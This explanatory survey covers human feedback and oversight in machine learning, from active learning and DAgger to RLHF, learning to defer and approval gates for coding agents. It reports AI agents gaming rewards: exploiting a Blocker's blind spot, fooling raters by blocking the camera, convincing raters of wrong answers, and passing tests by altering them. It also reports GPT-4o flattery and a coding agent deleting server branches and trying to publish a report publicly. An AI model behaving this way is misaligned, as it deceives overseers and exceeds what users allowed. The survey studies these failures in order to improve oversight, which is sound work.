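Before interactive tools, subject experts usually had to work through machine learning specialists. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project to group proteins by structure. The specialists produced a grouping, the biochemists pointed out proteins that didn't belong together, and the specialists adjusted the algorithm before the next meeting. This went on for months, until the specialists built a tool that let the biochemists compare many groupings in one sitting.

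Amershi and colleagues gathered studies of how people behave when they teach a program directly. Theorists of active learning call the person an "oracle", a source that supplies a correct label on request. But in one study, people teaching simple shapes to a robot found its constant questions annoying and one-sided, though the questions helped it learn. People also want to say why an answer is wrong. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues report in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* that users had willingly given plenty of such feedback. Users of an email sorter, for instance, suggested which words it should consider or ignore. Such advice can affect thousands of messages, rather than the single message a label describes.

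People's idea of a category may change while they label. Todd Kulesza, one of Amershi's co-authors, and his colleagues had nine experienced labellers sort the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same answer about 82 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, one would expect that much agreement if each answer had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, as in the spam example. But the labellers' answers changed partly because seeing more pages made them reconsider where the category ended, and averaging five answers to the same question can't correct for that. Kulesza's group built a tool that let people put doubtful items in named piles and decide about each pile later.

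Machine teaching builds on these findings and is meant to make the teacher, as well as the learning algorithm, more productive. Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft argued for it in 2017. Natarajan and colleagues describe it as borrowing from programming practice. The teacher breaks a problem into parts, teaches each separately, keeps track of versions, and searches the data for useful examples. The aim is to let experts with little data and no training in machine learning build a model.

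In the spam example, a teacher who knows $t$ can show the filter one message just below it and one just above. If the filter is programmed to assume that a teacher picked them, it can put the threshold between them after two labels instead of seven. Few people know their threshold that precisely, though, and Kulesza's labellers were still deciding where theirs was. A teacher can also volunteer an example of a rare category, which a program that selects the examples itself may need hundreds of labels to find.

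### When language models do the labelling

Large language models can now label text from a written description of the categories, with no training examples. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant to a topic and what position it took. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a crowd worker's label cost. But accuracy meant agreement with trained research assistants, so the experiment can't show that either ChatGPT or the crowd workers label better than those assistants. Newer models may do better than the one tested.

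Many labelling projects have since reversed the division of work, so that the language model labels everything and people write the instructions and check a sample. Practitioners don't expect this to end the need for human labels. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language processing, taken over the winter of 2024 to 2025. Of the 138 who had at some point lacked labelled data, 94 percent agreed that this lack was still a limiting factor, and only 30 percent thought that generating training data with AI was a viable solution for their own tasks.

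The survey found that active learning is still in use. Most of the 33 recent projects with human labellers chose examples by the model's uncertainty, as researchers did in 1994. Of the people who ran these projects, 28 would use active learning again. Respondents who had never tried it most often said they lacked the expertise. Romberg and colleagues had emailed 601 researchers who had published on active learning, so their respondents probably liked the method more than most.

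People who check a random sample of a model's labels may see no examples of a rare category, which is the problem Lewis and Gale started with. Suppose a language model labels 100,000 texts, and people check 500 at random and find 40 errors. The error rate is then about 8 percent, give or take 2.4 points. But if only one text in 1,000 belongs to the category that matters, the sample will probably include no texts from that category, and the model could be missing all of them without the checkers noticing.

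The checkers could instead review the labels the model is least certain about. They would probably find more errors per hour, but they could no longer estimate the overall error rate from their sample. They would also never see a group of texts that the model confidently mislabels, just as the neural network never queried the second triangle. A team that wants both to correct the labels and to measure their accuracy has to divide its checkers' time between uncertain texts and random ones.

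## Teaching agents by correction, reward and preference, since the late 2000s

A program that steers a car affects its own next input, whereas a text classifier's mistakes don't change which text it receives next. If the steering program turns slightly too far, its camera shows the edge of the road, and a teacher who always drove down the middle has given it no example of what to do there. Researchers call a program that acts in a series of situations an agent, and its rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy.

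### How one mistake leads to another

The most direct way to teach an agent is imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert and train the agent to predict the expert's action in each situation. Suppose the agent predicts wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert got into, and the task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a known limit on how badly this can go:

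$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the total cost, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. $T$ is squared because the agent has $T$ chances to make its first mistake and can then lose up to $T$ steps as a result. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the limit allows an extra cost of 100, which means failing at every step. An agent that does well until its first mistake and never recovers would be off course for about 37 of the 100 steps on average. A classifier with the same error rate would make one mistake in 100.

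Ross and his colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert demonstrates the task and the agent trains on the demonstration. The agent then attempts the task itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the agent got into. The agent trains again on all the answers so far and makes another attempt. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly

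$$u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a step or so, $u$ is about 1, and the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to about 1, up to a constant. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. Also, $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the situations that the learning agents got into, and keeping it at 1 percent there may be harder than on the expert's tidy route.

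Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. With ordinary imitation, more laps didn't help, because they were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the agent trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the agent had no example of getting free. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, where a wrong letter affects only a little of the next input. It raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

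DAgger is awkward for a human expert, who has to say how they would steer a kart that isn't responding to them. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert watch, take control when they judge it necessary, and then hand it back. The agent learns from what the expert did while in control.

### Rewards given by hand

Someone who can't fly a helicopter may still be able to tell whether an agent is flying one well, and reinforcement learning can use that judgement to train the agent. The agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. A program usually calculates the reward, for example from the score in a game, but a person can also supply it.

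Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people teach by reward. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, either in general or about a particular object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated each one as an evaluation of what Sophie had just done. But 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. About 70 percent of rewards were positive, and most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. All but one still taught her the task.

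In a follow-up paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people guide Sophie's next action, and the robot learned significantly better on several measures. People had been right to give hints, since a hint about the next action saves the agent from trying the others.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed TAMER, a different way to use a trainer's rewards. A person who rewards a move has usually already considered its later effects, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. It learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how the trainer would reward action $a$ in situation $s$, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If the trainer punishes that action enough, its predicted reward falls below that of another action, and the agent switches. Because people take at least 0.2 seconds to respond, in fast tasks TAMER spreads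 each reward over the actions of the previous fraction of a second.

After two practice runs, nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The best fully automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do so and had learned nothing in the first 500.

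An agent can learn to perform a task better than its trainer. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extends TAMER to agents that learn from screen images. In the study, nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER treats a reward as a measure of how good an action is. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people also consider what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, the dog was scripted to cut across the forbidden area, take a safe detour, or take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the experimenters recorded the workers' feedback on its first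 step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step in the third |
|---|---|
| Cut across the forbidden area | +9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function:

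$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and $V$ is the expected total from following the policy throughout. Suppose cutting across is worth 1, the detour 5 and the best route 8. The detour has an advantage of $5 - 1 = 4$ for a dog that always cuts across, and $5 - 8 = -3$ for a dog that always takes the best route. The fit isn't perfect, because the detour has an advantage of zero for a dog that always takes it, yet people punished that dog, perhaps because they were losing patience.

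Their algorithm, COACH, uses feedback as an estimate of this advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. The same trainer taught the robot only three of the five with TAMER, which also tended to forget. In one test, the robot received many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for staying still when a cylinder was also present. The single reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, so TAMER lowered the estimate and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay. One expert trainer's results don't show how ordinary users would do, but the forgetting follows directly from how TAMER uses rewards.

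### Blocking the worst actions

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. That is acceptable in Tetris but not when driving among pedestrians. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent certain mistakes before they happened. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe". A safe action replaced the blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it permanently took over the watching.

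Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain mistakes to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, deaths fell about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker for that game had done far worse. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay the first level, where points are easier to get. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not intervene, probably because its training data included nothing similar. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting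 mislabelled frames among the Blocker's 20,000 training examples, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The agent tried many actions and repeated those that earned points. This amounted to a search for the Blocker's errors, though the agent had no intent to deceive. The same problem arises with any learned substitute for a person's judgement if another program trains against it for long enough.

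Large penalties without blocking didn't work either, because the agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they apparently forgot to avoid the bottom of the screen. After an agent had stayed away from it for long enough, further training weakened what it had learned, and it had to go there again to relearn.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

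where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. But the agent was a beginner and attempted catastrophes constantly. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that careful would take about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, they estimated at least a year.

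So the safer an agent is, the more work it takes to train its overseer. The researchers suggested seeking out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, and calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The second idea is a form of active learning, except that the program must always ask when a new danger is near.

### Corrections in robot training

A person who takes over from a robot can prevent damage and also show the robot how to get out of trouble. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built around such corrections. It trained robot arms to insert computer parts, assemble a shelf and thread a belt over pulleys, among other tasks.

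For each task, a person first steers the arm by remote control to produce roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these images supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. During training, the robot practises by itself while the person watches. If the robot is stuck or about to enter a position it can't recover from, the person takes over with a hand-held controller. The system stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. The robot learns which actions lead to success and can improve on the person's, whereas DAgger trains a robot to copy the corrections.

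After one to two and a half hours of training on nearly all of the tasks, the robots succeeded in 100 of 100 attempts at each of 12 tasks. Robots trained mostly by HG-DAgger, with a comparable amount of human correction, averaged 49.7 percent and took almost twice as long per attempt. Three of the tasks show how much the live corrections mattered:

| Task | Imitation | Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations but no corrections | HIL-SERL |
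|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Extra demonstrations didn't make up for missing corrections on the first two tasks, probably because, as Ross and his colleagues explained, a correction starts from where the robot went wrong, while a demonstration shows what a competent person does. On the flipping task, which is over too quickly for anyone to intervene usefully, the robot did equally well without live corrections.

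A robot that succeeds in all of 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, which could be too high for a factory. The method also depends on how the person intervenes. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the system then overestimates how well the robot's own actions work. The robot improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise left it alone.

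Researchers have since tried to reduce the person's part in this. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second learning agent that decides when to interrupt the robot, what correction to make and when to return control, while a person remains as a safety backstop. It also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward, so it can learn from someone who recognises trouble but isn't good at fixing it. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), researchers now also use human interventions to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

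### Learning from comparisons

Correcting a robot requires a person to be present while it runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to judge an agent's behaviour afterwards, by watching two clips, each a second or two long, and choosing the better one. After about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. People can easily recognise a backflip, though it is hard to demonstrate with a joystick or define in a formula.

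This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A program called the reward model learns to give each clip a score, so that the scores predict people's choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_b - r_a}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of the two clips. If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer $a$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. If the person chooses $b$, training narrows the gap between the two scores. Once the reward model predicts choices reasonably well, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to behave in ways that score highly, and it can practise on millions of situations that nobody has looked at.

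Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they used only comparisons collected beforehand, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent's new behaviour exposed the missing part. As with DAgger, the teacher has to respond to the learner's current behaviour.

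OpenAI applied the method to language models that follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so this is an efficient use of a person's reading time. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, and then trained the language model to maximise

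$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model before this stage, and $\beta$ a constant. The second term is a penalty on answers that have become much more probable than they were before. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which people trained the reward model.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons, so the reward model was trained on inconsistent judgements.

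### When a high score stops meaning a good answer

The formula includes a penalty because a reward model only approximates what people prefer. As a language model trains against it, the answers improve at first. Later the model increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates, which is called over-optimisation. The Road Runner agent similarly found the corner that its Blocker misjudged.

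Measuring it directly would require people to judge a vast number of answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results against the large one. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true quality followed

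$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, with $\beta$ unrelated to the penalty above. Quality rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and at $d = \alpha/\beta$ all the improvement is gone. Meanwhile the score from the smaller model keeps rising, so the score alone doesn't tell developers when to stop. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

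Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the people comparing can't judge the work. OpenAI described an early example from the 2017 research, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of people who had been fooled.

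Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with language models. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. After RLHF, the model was no more accurate, but people more often judged its answers correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. People with an hour for each answer would presumably have caught more errors, but raters who work through thousands of comparisons don't have that much time.

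### Principles and automatic checks

Laboratories have responded partly by asking people for fewer individual judgements. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a method in which people write a short list of principles and a language model does much of the judging. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and is trained on the revisions. It then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons are used to train the reward model. In the original experiments, AI feedback replaced people's judgements about harmfulness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

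A program can score some tasks without a judge, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks for most of the training of its reasoning model R1. In its 2025 paper on R1, the company said it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit them. It did use a learned reward model for general helpfulness, but trained it on 66,000 comparisons from another DeepSeek model. It used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked the same exploitation.

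Other laboratories combine methods too. In its May 2025 report on Claude 4, Anthropic listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits as training methods. When it published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. In May 2025 OpenAI described rewarding answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written specification of model behaviour, and popular with users. Neither company said how much each component contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from people's comparisons of answers.

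People still make decisions when these methods are used, but about different things. They must write the principles and the tests, and a test can be as incomplete as a reward model. If a coding agent can pass by altering the test file, training will reward it for doing so. In HIL-SERL, the person who collects the images of success decides what counts as a finished job. People also decide how much weight each signal gets and whether the finished model is good enough to release.

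OpenAI got both of these last decisions wrong in April 2025. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By its own account, this weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check, and the updated model agreed with users far too readily. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the automated evaluations and the results from a small group of users looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and announced that in future, concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the measurements looked good.

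## Handing over and approving individual AI decisions, since the 2010s

Even a carefully trained and tested model will get some cases wrong, so whoever uses it has to decide which of its decisions a person should make or check. Checking every decision saves little labour, but some checking is needed to keep a person in the loop. Research on this choice began with machines that could withhold an answer.

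### From rejecting a case to deferring it

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for a rejection, the system should reject a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds $c$. With $c = 0.08$, it answers only when its chance of being right is at least 92 percent.

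Chow also showed how to calculate the system's error rate from how often it rejects cases at each threshold. If raising the threshold from 8 to 9 percent makes the system answer another 100 cases, it will get eight or nine of them wrong, and adding up the errors from each such step gives the total. This works without checking any answers, as long as the system's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

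A constant $c$ implies that whoever receives the rejected cases handles all of them equally well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the loss to expect from the person who will decide the case. They called this learning to defer. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out, the model should hand over case $x$ when

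$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) \;>\; P(\text{person wrong} \mid x) + c(x)$$

The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is wrong. The term $c(x)$ on the right is now only the penalty for asking the person, measured in errors.

Suppose the person is wrong 6 percent of the time and a review costs 2 percent as much as an error, so the employer would pay for up to 50 reviews to prevent one mistake. Handing over a case then has an expected cost of 0.08 errors, which is 0.06 for the person's mistakes plus 0.02 for the review. If the model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the case should go to the person. The model should decide if the chance is 5 percent, and also if it is 7 percent, because the person's slightly better accuracy is then worth less than the review costs.

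Mozannar and Sontag's model learns when to hand a case to a person by treating "hand it over" as one more possible answer. It trains on cases where engineers know both the right answer and the person's decision. For each case, training raises the score of the right answer. If the person was right, it also raises the score of handing over.

Training both parts together also lets the model specialise. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model is too simple to fit both groups at once. If the model is trained alone, it probably does badly on both groups because it has to fit a compromise between them. Training that takes the expert into account lets it concentrate on the smaller group and hand the larger one to the expert. However, both research teams tested their methods partly or wholly on simulated experts, which don't change their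 behaviour when the mix of cases changes.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The person's 6 percent error rate in the example is an average, and people and models often struggle with the same cases. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes every suspected one to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. If the person's error rate on the cases the model finds hard is 15 percent, handing one over has an expected loss of 0.17, so a model with a 10 percent chance of error should keep it. An employer who uses the average will therefore misjudge the cases that the model hands over. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't hand over cases from a group that the person judges unfairly.

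In principle, engineers can estimate the person's error separately for each kind of case. To do this, they need many human decisions on rare and difficult cases, and the correct answers to compare them with.

It also assumes that people judge a case the same way however it reaches them. Madras and his colleagues treated the person as a fixed function. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports experiments that cast doubt on this. When one category was more common in the training data, every deferral method the researchers tried changed the mix of cases it handed to people. In a user study, participants were less accurate on whichever category made up most of their cases, though the researchers don't consider this result conclusive. Wolfe found the opposite with X-ray images, where people missed the rare items, and it isn't obvious which effect would dominate in a given job.

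People's decisions also depend on what they know about the handover. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes tests on wildlife conservation data in which people did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding bad predictions from clinicians partly undid the harm those predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, meaning they missed more of what was there. Some may have taken the abstention to mean that the AI had found nothing.

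If such effects raise the person's error from 6 to 9 percent, the expected loss from handing over a case is 0.11, and the model should keep the case it has a 10 percent chance of getting wrong. An employer can't measure this rise in error from records of how people worked before the model was introduced.

### Are people and AI better together?

In most workplaces the model advises on every case and a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Each effect size is a Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

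On average, people with AI did better by 0.64 than people alone. They did worse by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An employer who cared only about the measured score would therefore, on average, have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

Combining a human with AI gave worse results than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options (effect size −0.27), and better results when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

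It mattered even more who was better to begin with. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
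| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so those who couldn't tell lowered the combined result. Some of the average loss may be an artefact, because the combined result is compared with whichever scored higher in that experiment, people alone or the AI alone, which slightly favours the one that was lucky. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

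Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, with an effect size of 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and the combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

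The second result is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 171 of the effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and they warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies. Still, the results agree in direction across two nearly separate sets of experiments on different kinds of AI.

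Neither analysis shows that the human should be removed from the decision. The experiments test ordinary performance on tasks with a known measure of success. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge because the law requires it, or because the doctor knows what the patient wants, and an average accuracy score doesn't account for either reason. But anyone who keeps a person in charge to reduce errors needs evidence that this person reduces them on this task.

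### How an approval gate works

Deferral suits a model that classifies one case after another. An AI agent built on a language model takes many steps towards a goal, such as fixing a program, and chooses the steps as it goes. The model only produces text. To delete a file or send a message, it writes a request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. A designer can put an approval gate in that software.

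Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The gate then works like this:

1. The model writes a request to delete a list of branches from the team's server.
2. The software holds the request, and the agent can't continue with that step.
3. The software shows the programmer the exact command. Ideally it also shows what the command will affect and whether anyone can undo it.
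4. The programmer approves the request, refuses it or changes it.
5. If the programmer approves, the software carries out exactly what the programmer saw.
6. The software records the request, the decision, who made it and the result.

When software outside the model carries out the action, the model can't skip the approval step by ignoring an instruction to wait. The action also must not change after approval. If the programmer approves a command to run a script and the agent can still edit the script, the command could run code that the programmer didn't approve.

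The branch example is based on a real incident. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A gate would have helped only if the user had noticed that the command was aimed at the server, which is often easy to overlook in the text of a command.

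Approving every action is the strictest arrangement. A programmer can instead approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, which takes much less time and is easier to think about. But a plan can't cover what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, a step that would not have appeared in the plan.

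In the loosest of the three arrangements, the agent runs while the programmer watches and can interrupt, which puts the programmer "on the loop". This works when mistakes unfold slowly or somebody can reverse them, but an agent can delete a branch before the programmer has time to read the command.

### What people do with the gates

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

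Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases), and in another 17 percent they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which would lead to more interruptions however closely they watched.

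The company also examined nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents. Claude classified about 73 percent as having some human involvement, which the company considers an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, even though mistakes are harder to spot in complex work. This is presumably because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

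When Claude Code did ask for permission, users nearly always gave it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent early on and 97 percent by August 2026. A high rate could mean that people trust the agent for good reason, that they have stopped reading the prompts, or that the prompts cover the wrong actions. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because dangerous requests are rare and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request.

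The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented, so they do read and object when a question seems worth answering. Many of those rejections were probably about taste or method, not danger. Anthropic also ran an experiment to see whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

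The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

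People refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. As in the melanoma example, the second judge tended to miss the same cases as the first. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer stopped alone.

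The experiment was limited because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic reviewer beats manual approval. But the share of people who turn off the permission checks suggests that real users are tired of them too. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

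So fatigue is a large part of the explanation, and badly chosen requests help cause it, much as frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore real ones.

### How many reviewers it takes

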